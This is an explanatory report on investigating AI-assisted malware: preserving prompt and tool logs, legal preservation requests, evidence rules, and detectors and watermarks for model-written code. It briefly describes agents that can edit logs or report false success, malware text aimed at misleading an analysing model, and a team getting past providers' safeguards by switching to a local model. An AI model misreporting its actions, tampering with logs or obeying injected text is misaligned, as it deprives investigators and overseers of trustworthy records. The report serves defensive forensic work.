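AI systems can change this order. Many agents work inside a container, an isolated environment that software creates for one task and may delete minutes later. The files in it can disappear as quickly as the contents of memory. Brezinski and Killalea rank logs on other machines as less urgent than disks, which makes sense if somebody is keeping those logs. But if a provider deletes prompts on a schedule, the prompts may be gone while investigators still have the attacker's disk.

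### Isolate, copy, then stop

The usual compromise is to contain a machine without turning it off. Responders first block all its network traffic except their own connection. This stops further theft and cuts an agent off from any model hosted by a provider, but keeps the programs in memory. The responders then copy the memory, take a snapshot of the disks and record a fingerprint of each copy before they stop the job.

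Brezinski and Killalea warn against trusting programs already on the machine, so responders should bring their own tools on read-only media. They also advise analysing a second copy of the evidence and leaving the first alone, because opening a file can change its recorded access time.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. If an expert recalculates the fingerprint later and it matches, the copy has almost certainly not changed since collection, although the match doesn't show that the original file was genuine. One tool that Brezinski and Killalea suggest uses the hash function SHA-1. Researchers have since created different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, so investigators now prefer stronger functions such as SHA-256.

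Copying time affects the order of the steps. At one gigabyte a second, responders can copy 64 gigabytes of memory in about a minute. Copying a two-terabyte disk at 200 megabytes a second takes almost three hours, but an ordinary disk keeps its contents without power. Responders in a hurry can therefore copy the memory, stop the machine and copy the disk later. They can't do this with a container or rented server whose storage disappears when it stops.

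Brezinski and Killalea point out that isolating a machine can destroy evidence, because some malware checks whether it is still online and wipes the evidence if it isn't. If the attacker is using a virtual machine, the company hosting it may be able to pause it and copy its memory from outside, which gives the malware no chance to react.

### When to cut at once

Even a minute's delay in cutting access can be too long. Ransomware that has started encrypting files doesn't need a network connection to continue, so isolating the computer won't save the files on it. An agent can also reach more machines while responders are still copying the first. In *Views on AI & the Anthropic Report* (2026), the forensic analyst Harlan Carvey suggests that the organisations attacked in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign probably saw something "fast and loud", with traces much closer together than a human intruder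 would leave.

The evidence may also have little value. Few malware incidents lead to a prosecution, and Brezinski and Killalea say administrators need not follow their guidelines rigidly every time. Responders can reasonably take a minute to copy memory if the intruder is reading one mailbox, but if ransomware is encrypting thousands of hospital records a minute, they should cut off access first and accept the loss of evidence.

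They can reduce that loss by having machines send their logs to a separate system beforehand, so that much of the evidence survives a sudden shutdown. Carvey also notes that investigators have moved towards "triage collections", because the data they need is often only a few megabytes and a full disk copy can take hours.

Model providers face a much weaker conflict between saving evidence and cutting access, because they can revoke a key immediately and keep the account's records, including the prompts, though they lose the chance to watch the attacker. A provider should therefore suspend a malicious account rather than delete it.

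### What investigators need from an AI system

Prompts and answers show what a user wanted and what the model supplied. Investigators also need the exact model version and its settings, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. Tool calls, the commands an agent passes to other software, are often better evidence than its conversation. A model may write that it has copied a database when the command failed, but the tool's record should show the error.

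Many agents also read a file of the user's standing instructions at the start of each session, and a separate permission file may list commands the agent can run without asking. API keys can link this material to an account. Investigators have to store any copies securely, because the keys and passwords in them may still work.

Investigators can't replace a missing answer by entering the same prompt again. A language model produces code one token, or short piece of text, at a time. It gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

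pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. T is a setting called the temperature, and a lower value makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely. If the software has a 99% chance of picking the same token as before at every step, the chance of getting an identical 500-token program is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Rerunning a prompt may produce a different result even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Providers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which token scores highest. The provider may also have changed the model or its hidden instructions, and an agent's tools may return different results the second time. An open-weight model is easier to test because investigators can keep an exact copy, but they still need to reproduce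 the software, settings and earlier conversation. If a rerun produces different code, that doesn't clear a suspect, and similar code doesn't prove that the suspect used that model.

The original record therefore has to survive, and an intruder with full control of a machine can edit the logs on it. So can an agent with the same permissions. The machine should send each entry, as it occurs, to a separate system where it can add entries but not change or delete them. The receiving system can also chain the entries together. If eₙ is the latest entry and H is a hash function, then

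hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by eₙ).

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an investigator who has an independent copy of the latest one can detect the change. The chain doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when it arrived, so investigators have to check for that by comparing records from different sources, such as the victim's network and the model provider.

An agent's account of what happened cannot replace saved evidence, because it is newly generated text rather than a log, and it may be wrong. In one case that Cisco Talos studied, the user asked an AI assistant to reconstruct "who changed what and when" after the assistant's own changes had caused faults.

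### The logs attackers left behind

The best evidence of what these records contain comes from Cisco Talos' August 2026 study. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save records on the user's own machine, and the researchers collected files that attackers had left exposed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had put them online by accident, so the sample leans towards careless people. Talos also doesn't say how many files or attackers the sample includes. The study shows how much an investigator can learn from a single case, but it can't show how common any kind of misuse is.

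| User | What Talos recovered | What it showed | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Conversations | The user apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs | The contents of several text files |
| Bulk-mail operator | Five long sessions | The assistant did most of the programming | Whether the emails drafted for a later campaign went out |
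| French-speaking credential thief | Instruction and permission files, tools and stolen data | The purpose and scale of the theft | What the user and model said to each other |
| Turkish-speaking operator of a cryptocurrency-mining scheme | Conversations, mining tools and payment logs | The scheme worked and earned money | Whether AI helped to create the mining tools |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | 64 sessions | The assistant ran more than 500 commands | Whether the targets had agreed to all of the tests |

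Intent often became clear only over a whole conversation. The builder of the traffic tool first described it as a test of home network defences, then complained that bots weren't connecting. The French-speaking thief's instruction file described how to extract credentials, check that they worked and download whatever they unlocked. The permission file approved 121 kinds of command in advance, including ones that tried credentials on live services, which would make it hard to argue that the agent had acted without its user's knowledge.

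The same kind of file can help clear an innocent person. Talos found a workspace for a bug-bounty project that listed which systems the researcher could test, which were off limits and how much each type of flaw was worth. The workspace also held more than 40 findings, each with supporting evidence, and Talos judged the work legitimate.

Different parts of the Portuguese-speaking tester's records could help a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, which is a good reason to preserve all of them. The user kept test spreadsheets and had a report in a security company's name, but also acknowledged that one server didn't belong to the target and later had the assistant try passwords on it. Another session recorded about 1.9 million password attempts, all unsuccessful.

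The logs were also good evidence of how skilled the operators were. The bulk-mail operator understood how email providers limit senders but often gave the assistant instructions as short as "u do it". The French-speaking thief could run a large operation, yet the code contained duplicated sections and features that didn't work. Talos concluded that AI had extended what both could do. That could matter when a court decides whether a suspect was capable of an attack, because weak programming skills no longer rule out a suspect.

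Identity was harder to establish. Notes in French supported a medium-confidence judgement that the thief spoke French. Colloquial Turkish strongly suggested a Turkish speaker, but Talos was less confident that the person was in Turkey and said language alone couldn't establish nationality. Another attacker's file paths exposed a username. Axios reported that some attackers also appeared to use compromised business accounts. A provider's billing record might therefore name a victim rather than the attacker.

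A log can prove that somebody typed something, but not that it was true. The bulk-mail operator told the assistant that the recipients were former members of a website, but the names of the mailing lists and old public complaints about the site contradicted this. An agent that attacked apps on the messaging service Telegram kept a diary of its actions, which an investigator would have to check against the victims' records. In the mining case, the proof that the scheme had worked came from ordinary records of connected machines and payments, not from the conversations with AI.

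Carvey doubts that attackers' prompts are much use to defenders, because the tools and techniques in the GTG-1002 campaign were familiar. That is a fair point about detecting the next attack, but the Talos cases suggest that prompts are more useful to an investigator who must establish what a particular person knew and wanted.

### Getting records from a provider

A victim usually can't make a model provider preserve an attacker's records, but a US government agency can. Subsection (f) of *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (18 U.S.C. 2703) requires a communications or remote computing provider to preserve the records it has when an agency asks. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. A company under attack therefore has good reason to contact the police early, even if it is unsure whether it wants a prosecution.

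According to USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, an agency can require a provider to preserve records without a court order, but the request doesn't cover records created later. If the police send a request on Monday and the attacker continues on Tuesday, the police need another request to preserve Tuesday's prompts. A preservation request also doesn't entitle them to read the records.

Under the U.S. Code, investigators can get a customer's name, address, session times, network addresses and payment details with a subpoena. Other account records generally require a warrant, the customer's consent or a court order based on specific facts. The contents of communications require a warrant in some cases, while in others a subpoena or court order is enough, with notice to the customer. A warrant is the safest choice for prompts.

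The law dates from 1986, and it is unclear how well it fits chatbots. Its section on remote computing covers material that a provider holds solely to store or process it for the customer. A lawyer could argue that this wording excludes prompts that a company also uses to train its models.

Foreign providers are a bigger obstacle. The vote-taking malware CLOSEDQUORUM, for example, can query two Chinese models, a French one and Google's. A US request to Google might preserve one quarter of the voting record. Investigators would probably need help from foreign governments to get the rest, and the prompts might be gone before that help arrived.

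How long providers keep prompts depends on the company, the product and the contract. Some business customers arrange for a provider to store none. Police who learn of an attack months later may find payment details but no conversations, and a preservation request can't recover what the provider has already deleted.

Keeping everything for longer would help investigators but greatly reduce everyone else's privacy. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are attackers. If it stored all conversations for an extra year, it would keep those of about 100,000 other people for every attacker. A provider can instead delete most prompts on schedule and keep those from suspicious accounts, although this loses the records of attackers it hasn't noticed.

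Prosecutors, lawyers and judges are already using chatbot histories. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 US cases in two years, and that experts say the records reveal thought and intent unusually clearly. This makes them valuable in a malware case, though using them in other cases would be intrusive. If an attacker used a stolen key, the log may also contain the key owner's business plans or medical questions, which investigators should separate out before sharing the evidence.

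The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, objects to preservation requests themselves. Police can seize evidence without a warrant if they have probable cause and the evidence might otherwise disappear, but a request under section 2703(f) requires neither probable cause nor any other factual basis. It lets the government stop people from deleting their own conversations before anyone has shown a reason to suspect them, even though police still can't read the preserved data without meeting the usual standards.

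### From a hard disk to a courtroom

Once investigators have the records, they must document the chain of custody, which covers who found each item, who handled or stored it, and when it changed hands. Brezinski and Killalea say evidence must be admissible, authentic, complete, reliable and believable. The evidence in the traffic-tool case would be hard to present as complete, because the conversation refers to text files that Talos couldn't recover.

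Investigators should also record how far each machine's clock differs from standard time. An agent making five requests a second can complete 50 actions in ten seconds. If the victim's clock is ten seconds slow, investigators comparing the victim's log with the provider's could conclude that a theft came before the command that caused it.

Under current US federal rules, a party offering a prompt log needs enough evidence to support a finding that it is genuine. A provider can explain how its system made the record. A log from a suspect's laptop may be a plain text file that anyone could edit, so matching entries in the provider's records would make it much more convincing.

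Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses a different problem, the use of an AI system's conclusions as evidence. A prosecutor might, for example, offer a model's finding that two pieces of malware had the same author, without calling an expert. The revised draft in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would hold such evidence to the same reliability standards as expert testimony and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. An ordinary prompt log would probably fall outside the rule if the prosecutor used it only to show the user's prompts and the model's output.

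Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. An investigator who used a hosted model and saved only its final answer might struggle to establish any of these.

Lawyers disagree about whether courts need proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Some told the committee that the problem had not yet arisen, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said it was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Others disagreed about whether an expert should always be required or good test results could be enough. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule, and in June its parent committee sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that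 the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

That project includes draft Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence. This rule could matter more for prompt logs, because a model can easily write a false one. Anyone alleging a forgery would first have to produce evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Furman reports that the committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with deepfakes.

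### Using models to read the evidence

An agent can create more records in an hour than a person can read in a day, so investigators use models to build timelines, explain code and find suspicious entries. Hugging Face's team tried to use commercial models to analyse its July intrusion, which left some 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. DeGrazia recounts in *When Frontier Models Say No* that the team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

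DeGrazia recommends having a local model ready before an incident. This is good advice, but DeGrazia teaches a course on using local models for forensic work and so has an interest in promoting the method. A local model also gives investigators a fixed version to preserve with the case, which should make its analysis easier to audit.

A model run locally can still give wrong answers. *LCC-LLM* (Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that invent threat claims, report network addresses or other indicators that the evidence doesn't support, and assign code to the wrong malware family or attack technique. A responder who blocks an invented address may cut off a legitimate service and leave the one the malware uses open.

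Their own system is designed to prevent this by combining a model with conventional code-analysis tools and checking the model's claims against other sources. Across 43 types of task, its answers had an average semantic similarity of 0.634 to the reference answers. This score measures how close two texts are in meaning, not the share of answers that were correct. A report with one wrong digit in a server's network address could score almost perfectly and still be useless for finding the server.

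Missing data causes a less obvious error. Carvey recalls asking a response team whether it had seen attackers use a particular Windows feature to keep their access. The team said no, but its software had never processed the files that would have contained the evidence. A model given the same incomplete data could make the same mistake in a confident, well-written report. If a computer doesn't record successful logins, for example, Carvey says a model might invent the source of a login and use it to blame an attacker.

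Malware can contain text meant to mislead the model that examines it, so investigators should have the model treat everything in the evidence as data rather than as instructions, and prevent it from altering the files or contacting other systems. They should also require the model to cite the log entry behind each claim. A simple program can confirm that the entry exists and contains the address or time cited, but a person must judge whether the entry supports the claim.

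## Can code be shown to have been written by a model?

A prompt log can show that somebody asked a model for malware, but many investigators start with only the malware. They need different evidence to establish that a model wrote it, that a particular model wrote it, or that a particular person asked for it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why it might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote the code | The style of the source code, a detector's score, the developer's plans and drafts | People sometimes write in the same style |
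| A particular model wrote it | A watermark, session files that name the model, a provider's record of the same code | Models that learned from similar code write alike |
| A particular person asked for it | A prompt log, along with proof that the person controlled the account or computer | Someone may have stolen the account or shared the computer |

Whether a model wrote a piece of code is usually a matter of degree. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) notes that purely AI-generated code is rare in practice. Developers often start a program and have a model finish it, or ask a model to rewrite what they have. A script described as "AI-written" can therefore have half its lines written by a person.

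### The marks analysts look for

On 3 June 2026 an intruder used stolen credentials to open a remote session on a company's Windows server, and within minutes ran a script called Untitled1.ps1. The script mapped the company's Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records an organisation's users and computers. The security company Huntress rebuilt the script from PowerShell logs, and its *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* explains why it considers the script "undeniably AI-generated".

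The best clue is the script's title, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". It suggests that someone kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until it returned a working version. People who share scripts online also use titles like this, but an intruder writing a private tool would have little reason to.

The script also tried five ways of finding the server that runs Active Directory, whereas Huntress would expect a human to choose one or two. The last was a fixed server name, an example that the intruder had never replaced with a real one. The script printed its progress in four colours and wrote a web page summarising what it had collected. An intruder doesn't need a polished report, so a model may have added it as a helpful extra. The colours could be a human's choice, since Huntress' analyst also likes coloured output.

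Lindsay Kaye, who heads threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security, described signs of AI-written code in an interview, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026). Kaye looks for comments describing each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis, and for log messages that share one structure and have good spelling and grammar. Kaye added that not all code with these features comes from a model, and said they had not knowingly analysed any malware written entirely by AI while at HUMAN Security.

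Kaye and Huntress disagree about placeholders. Huntress calls the unedited placeholder server name its most glaring piece of evidence. Kaye lists placeholder names among the things that haven't changed in five years, because malware authors have long copied example code from the internet without editing it. That makes the placeholder weak evidence of AI, though it does show that the intruder copied the code from somewhere and didn't read it closely.

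Comments that explain each function are a better sign that a model wrote the code, but only in malware. Kaye notes that such comments are good practice in ordinary software and that malware authors don't normally write them. They can therefore help an analyst who already knows that a script is malicious, but not one sorting through a company's ordinary scripts, because careful employees write them too.

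Some reports of AI-assisted malware give no evidence from the code that a reader could check. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky has seen AI-assisted development in malware from the FunkSec group, and that attackers in the 2025 RevengeHotels campaign used models to write parts of the code that infected machines and downloaded further programs. The article doesn't describe any feature of the code that led to these conclusions, though Kaspersky may have good evidence for them.

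Several weak marks can add up to a strong case if they are independent. For each mark, the calculation is

odds after = odds before × (share of AI-written scripts with the mark ÷ share of human-written scripts with it).

Suppose a script is equally likely to come from a person or a model, and that coloured output appears in 60% of AI-written scripts and 20% of human ones. Seeing coloured output raises the odds of AI authorship to 3 to 1, or 75%. Four independent features of that strength would raise them to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. However, these features tend to occur together in human code too. Someone writing a script for beginners might comment every function, colour the output and include a sample server name, so the real odds would be lower. Huntress doesn't measure how often human-written scripts have the same features. Its conclusion is probably right, mainly because of the title,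 but "undeniably" is too strong.

### What compiling removes

A script such as Untitled1.ps1 runs from its source code, so an analyst can read its comments and see its layout. Most Windows malware, however, reaches its victims in compiled form. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, discards the comments, indentation and blank lines, and may rearrange the instructions to make the program faster. Developers usually also remove the names of variables and most functions before release.

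Text that a program displays or logs survives compilation, so Kaye looks for uniform messages and emojis in compiled malware. A redundant fallback may survive too, but an analyst has to reconstruct it from the processor's instructions. Decompilers, which turn compiled programs back into something like source code, can't restore everything. If the developer has also scrambled the code to hinder analysis, Kaye finds it hard to tell whether a person or a model devised the method.

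Some of a programmer's style can survive compiling. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reviews research in which analysts identified authors from compiled programs less accurately than from source code, but far more often than by chance. This is encouraging, but telling known programmers apart is a different task from deciding whether a model wrote an unfamiliar piece of malware.

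### FunkSec's builds and VoidLink's files

Evidence about how a developer worked can be more useful than the style of the code. The case that AI wrote FunkSec's ransomware depends partly on PDB paths, which are the locations of debugging files on the developer's computer. Windows compilers often record these paths in the finished program. Unit 42 found the names Dev, Funksec, Darkzone and Darkfunk in the paths, and concluded that one developer was reworking the same code under several names.

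These names help link the builds to one another, but they don't show whether a model was involved. The inference that one was involved comes from the pace of seven builds in six days. A person can change a ransom note and recompile a program within minutes, so the pace would be impressive only if each build contained a lot of new code. Unit 42 reports that the builds shared a codebase and used similar methods to avoid detection, but it doesn't report how much code changed between them. The pace alone is weak evidence of AI.

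The evidence is much stronger for VoidLink, a malware framework that analysts first took for a team's work. Check Point Research's *VoidLink The Cloud Native Malware Framework* credited its developers with expertise in several programming languages and deep knowledge of operating systems. The researchers then found a folder that the developer had left open on a server. It held the source code and files from TRAE SOLO, an AI assistant built into a code editor. The assistant automatically saves parts of its user's instructions in these files, which the developer had apparently copied to the server along with the code.

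Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) uses planning and test files to reconstruct how the malware was developed. The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, described 20 weeks of work by three teams, one each for Zig, C and Go. A test record dated 4 December showed a working program of more than 88,000 lines. That is about 12,600 lines a day, far more than one person could write and test. A model had written the plan, and the three teams apparently never existed.

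Dates in a developer's files can be wrong, but someone had uploaded a compiled version of VoidLink to VirusTotal by then, which gave the researchers a date from outside the developer's computer. They also found that the source code closely followed the coding rules in the plans. When they gave those plans to a model in the same editor, the model began producing code with a similar structure and content. The experiment shows that a model could have built VoidLink from the plans, and VoidLink was built so quickly that a person working alone is very unlikely to have done it.

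Even so, the files establish only the first of the three claims. Check Point Research identifies the coding assistant but not the model behind it. The researchers think one person probably directed the work but don't name anyone. They also ask how many other advanced frameworks were built using AI but left no such files. The code alone may not show whether AI wrote it, since experienced analysts had studied VoidLink and credited it to skilled developers.

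### How a detector scores code

Researchers have tried to replace an analyst's judgement with software that estimates whether a model wrote a piece of source code. The simplest detectors measure features such as the number of lines, the average length of names, the share of blank lines and how deeply instructions are nested. A classifier learns which combinations are typical of models from examples labelled as human-written or model-written.

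Other detectors measure how predictable the code is. Code that a model wrote tends to contain tokens to which models give a high probability. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used method, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in a sample and compares the total, L, with the totals for alternatives that a model might have chosen:

score = (L − μ) ÷ σ,

where μ is the average total for the alternatives and σ is their standard deviation. A high score means that the sample is more predictable than most of the alternatives, which points to a model. The detector needs no labelled examples.

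Detecting model authorship works less well for code than for ordinary writing. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) explains that the rules of a programming language reduce the differences between human and machine choices. After "for i in range", for instance, a Python programmer and a model both have to write an opening bracket.

A third kind of detector is a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of code samples labelled "human" or "AI". It finds its own patterns, which can make it very accurate on code similar to those samples but can also make its results hard to challenge in court. Djire also tested showing the code to a chatbot and asking who wrote it, which requires no training.

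### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds while its model writes. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before picking the next token. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens later.

Human-written code should contain about as many green tokens as red ones. If G of a sample's N tokens are green, the test calculates

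z = (G − N/2) ÷ √(N/4).

A sample with 130 green tokens out of 200 gives z = 4.2. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 50,000 samples, so the watermark would be strong evidence that a model wrote the code.

Code is again difficult to watermark because many tokens leave no choice. Suppose that only 40 of the 200 tokens have a reasonable alternative. Even if the watermark makes all 40 green, about half of the other 160 will be green by chance, for a total of 120. That gives z = 2.8, which human-written code would reach about once in 350 samples. A company that checked 100,000 human-written scripts would get nearly 300 false matches. The test is stronger for longer programs and weaker if someone renames variables or rewrites lines. Compiling the program removes the token sequence needed for the test.

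A watermark is the only one of these methods that could reliably identify a provider's model, because each provider would have its own key. But the provider has to choose to add a watermark, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the code. None of the reports on FunkSec, VoidLink or the Huntress script mentions a watermark.

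### What happens with unfamiliar code

Studies of detectors usually report an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) with recall R (the share of AI-written samples that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Many studies report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human-written and AI-written code. A detector can't score well on this measure just by giving every sample the same label. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 if half the samples are AI-written.

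Detectors can score almost perfectly on code that resembles their training data. Orel and colleagues used 43 models to collect more than a million samples in seven programming languages, including general software, answers to programming puzzles and research code. A detector trained on this collection scored 0.99 on samples it hadn't seen. When they trained a smaller version only on puzzle answers, it scored 0.98 on other puzzle answers but 0.50 on general software. These scores are weighted averages rather than macro F1, but the drop is too large for the difference to matter.

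Scores fall less on a new programming language if it is similar to the one used in training. A version trained only on Java scored 0.96 on C#, which has similar grammar, while one trained only on JavaScript scored 0.69 on Python.

SemEval-2026 Task 13, a public competition, tested whether detectors work on unfamiliar code. Teams trained their detectors on answers to programming puzzles in Python, C++ and Java, then had to classify code that included new languages, research code and production software. In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) report that their detector's F1 fell from 0.99 on its training data to 0.35 on unfamiliar code. It still caught 88% of the AI-written samples, but almost four in five of the samples it flagged were not AI-written (precision 0.22).

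Stronger entries had the same problem to a lesser degree. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes a detector that came tenth out of 81 with a macro F1 of 0.70. At its normal setting it scored 0.48, no better than guessing, and it improved only when the team set it to flag code solely at 100% confidence. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports a fall from 0.99 to 0.85, and its detector wrongly labelled about a quarter of the human-written samples as AI. The paper's overall accuracy doesn't match its results for each class, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

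Two of their examples count against relying on comments to identify AI-written code. The detector labelled a human-written function as AI, apparently because it was very short and had no comments. It labelled a heavily commented GPT-4 function as human because the comments resembled a tutorial, whereas Kaye would have taken those comments as a sign of AI.

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, with two million code samples from people and 77 models. The detectors trained for it had an average macro F1 of 0.63 on familiar kinds of program in familiar languages. The average fell to 0.42 when only the language was new and to 0.20 when only the kind of program was new. Across the whole test, none of the trained detectors did better than random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.62 on a sample of the data when asked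 to reason before answering.

Some human-written samples were misclassified as AI-written by every detector in the main test, whereas at least one detector correctly identified each AI-written sample. Orel and colleagues examined those human samples and found no consistent signs of AI. The code was unlike the human code in the training data, so a programmer with an unusual style is more likely to face a false accusation.

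Detectors have had mixed results on code from new models. Orel and colleagues report that the best detectors on an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, kept an F1 above 0.80 on code from unseen models and on paraphrased code. But when Djire tested two specialised detectors on code from seven models, the detectors labelled nearly everything as AI-written. Their accuracy was 50% because half the samples in each comparison were AI-written. Of the chatbots tested as detectors, GPT-5-mini did best, with F1 scores from 0.75 to 0.95. Claude Sonnet 5 classified about 71% of samples correctly when the AI-written half came from ChatGPT, but only 37% when it came from StarCoder, an older open-weight model.

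Djire argues that detectors have a "half-life" because they become obsolete as models change. That is plausible, but the test used only 18 programming problems and mostly old models. The results are clearer evidence that detectors can fail on unfamiliar code than that they become obsolete over time.

Detectors also make mistakes on edited code. The best detector in AICD Bench recognised only 39% of samples that combined human and AI work, and labelled most of the rest as entirely AI-written. Orel and colleagues also tested detectors on code from models they had steered towards a human style. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised 10% of it, while their own detector recognised 92% after training on similar samples. Training clearly helps if researchers know in advance what kind of disguise to expect.

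Malware would probably be among the harder cases. Neither of these two collections has a malware category or includes PowerShell, the language of the Huntress script. Both also leave out code that is unusually long, complex or badly formed, which would exclude much of what malware authors write to frustrate analysis. Researchers may also struggle to find code for future tests that was reliably written by humans. Orel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "human" samples date from after coding assistants became popular and may contain AI-written code.

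### Naming the model

Identifying which model wrote the code is even harder. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites a study in which a classifier distinguished C programs from five leading models with 94.5% accuracy, but every program tested came from one of those five. An investigator can't assume that about unknown code. If a sixth model had written it, the classifier would still attribute it to one of the five, because those are its only possible answers.

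Accuracy falls sharply when detectors must choose among more possible sources. AICD Bench tests whether they can attribute code to a human or to one of 11 families of related models. The best detector had a macro F1 of 0.33. It correctly identified 81% of the samples from OpenAI's models but only 7% of those from DeepSeek's, and it mislabeled almost half of StarCoder's as human-written. When the code came from a new member of a known family, the average score across detectors fell from 0.15 to 0.05. In the SemEval competition's version of the task, Skurla and colleagues scored 0.40.

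Chauhan and Nur suggest that models write similar code because they have similar designs and learn from much of the same public code, and because a programming puzzle has only a few sensible solutions. Headline accuracy figures can be misleading. Their first classifier was 88% accurate only because 88% of the samples were human-written and it labelled almost everything as human.

A detector's guess about which model wrote a program might help an investigator decide which provider to contact first, but it isn't strong enough to support an accusation. An API key inside the program doesn't prove authorship either, because it only shows which service the program calls. Another model or a person may have written the code.

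Nothing in the code can identify the person who asked for it, unless that person left a name or something similar. A provider could in principle give each account its own watermark, but the watermark would identify only the account, which might be stolen.

### A hundred malicious scripts in 100,000

Using AI authorship as a warning sign would fail even with a good detector. In an illustrative example, a company has 100,000 scripts, of which 100 are malicious. A model wrote 60 of the malicious scripts and half of the harmless ones. The detector flags 90% of AI-written scripts and 5% of human-written ones.

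| Scripts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI-written | 60 | 54 |
| Malicious, human-written | 40 | 2 |
| Harmless, AI-written | 49,950 | 44,955 |
| Harmless, human-written | 49,950 | about 2,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 47,500 |

The team would have to examine about 47,500 scripts to find 56 malicious ones, and would miss the other 44. About 0.12% of the flagged scripts would be malicious, compared with 0.10% of all the scripts tested.

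Even a detector of AI-written code that made no mistakes would flag 50,010 scripts, of which only 60 (0.12%) would be malicious, because so many people use AI for honest work. If attackers use AI only slightly more often than employees do, knowing that a model wrote a script is very weak evidence that the script is malicious.

The test is more useful where honest AI use is rare, but still not useful enough. If models wrote only 1% of the harmless scripts, the original detector would flag about 5,900 scripts, and just under 1% of those would be malicious. Most of the false alarms would come from the 5% of human-written scripts that the detector mistakes for AI-written ones.

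That error rate may be optimistic. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) gives results for language models not trained for the task. One wrongly flagged about 5% of human-written code, as in the example, but caught only 24% of the AI-written code. A larger model caught 64% but wrongly flagged 29% of the human-written code.

The same detector gives a very different result once the team knows which scripts are malicious. It flags 56 of the 100 malicious scripts, and a model wrote 54 of those 56 (96%). With the larger model's error rates, the figure would be about 77%. An investigator who wants to know how an attacker works could use either result as a lead, but not as proof.

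### When authorship helps an investigation

Learning that a model wrote the code can change what investigators believe about the attacker. With VoidLink, they had been looking for an organised team with months of funding, but the files pointed to one capable person working for about a week. The malware was as dangerous as before, but there were many more possible suspects. Good code is now much weaker evidence of an experienced programmer or a well-funded group.

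Evidence of AI authorship gives investigators a reason to look for saved coding sessions and to ask the police early to send the provider a preservation request. A script's style is enough to justify that request, though it would be weak evidence at trial.

Recognizing model-written code can also save defenders some wasted effort. Huntress expects that nobody will use Untitled1.ps1 again in exactly the same form, so searching other companies' networks for its fingerprint would probably find nothing. Companies can more usefully search for the intruder's other tools. About half an hour after running the script, the intruder installed s5cmd, a legitimate program that moves files to and from Amazon's cloud storage and that criminals often use to steal data. The intruder then ran SharpShares, a known tool for finding shared folders. A company can also close the stolen account and end the remote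 session without knowing who or what wrote the script.

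## Does cutting off a model or a machine stop the attack?

Cutting off a model or a machine stops an attack only if the attack still needs it and the attacker cannot quickly replace it. Ending an intruder's remote session, for example, will not stop the attack if the intruder can log in again with a second password or has left a program running that needs no further instructions.

### What each cut stops

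The table compares four cuts. An account may have several keys, so closing it goes further than revoking one of them.

| | Revoke the key | Close the account | Shut down the server | Cut the network connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written malware | Stops nothing. Released copies keep running. | Delays the next version. Released copies keep running. | Stops remote instructions and uploads, if the malware uses that server. Encryption of local files continues. | Stops theft and remote instructions. Encryption of local files continues. |
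| LLM-enabled malware | Stops new commands in every copy that carries only that key. Copies with a spare key continue. | Stops every key on the account. Copies that use another account or provider continue. | Stops new commands if the model runs there. If the server only receives stolen files, the model still answers. | Stops calls to a remote model. A model on the same machine still answers. |
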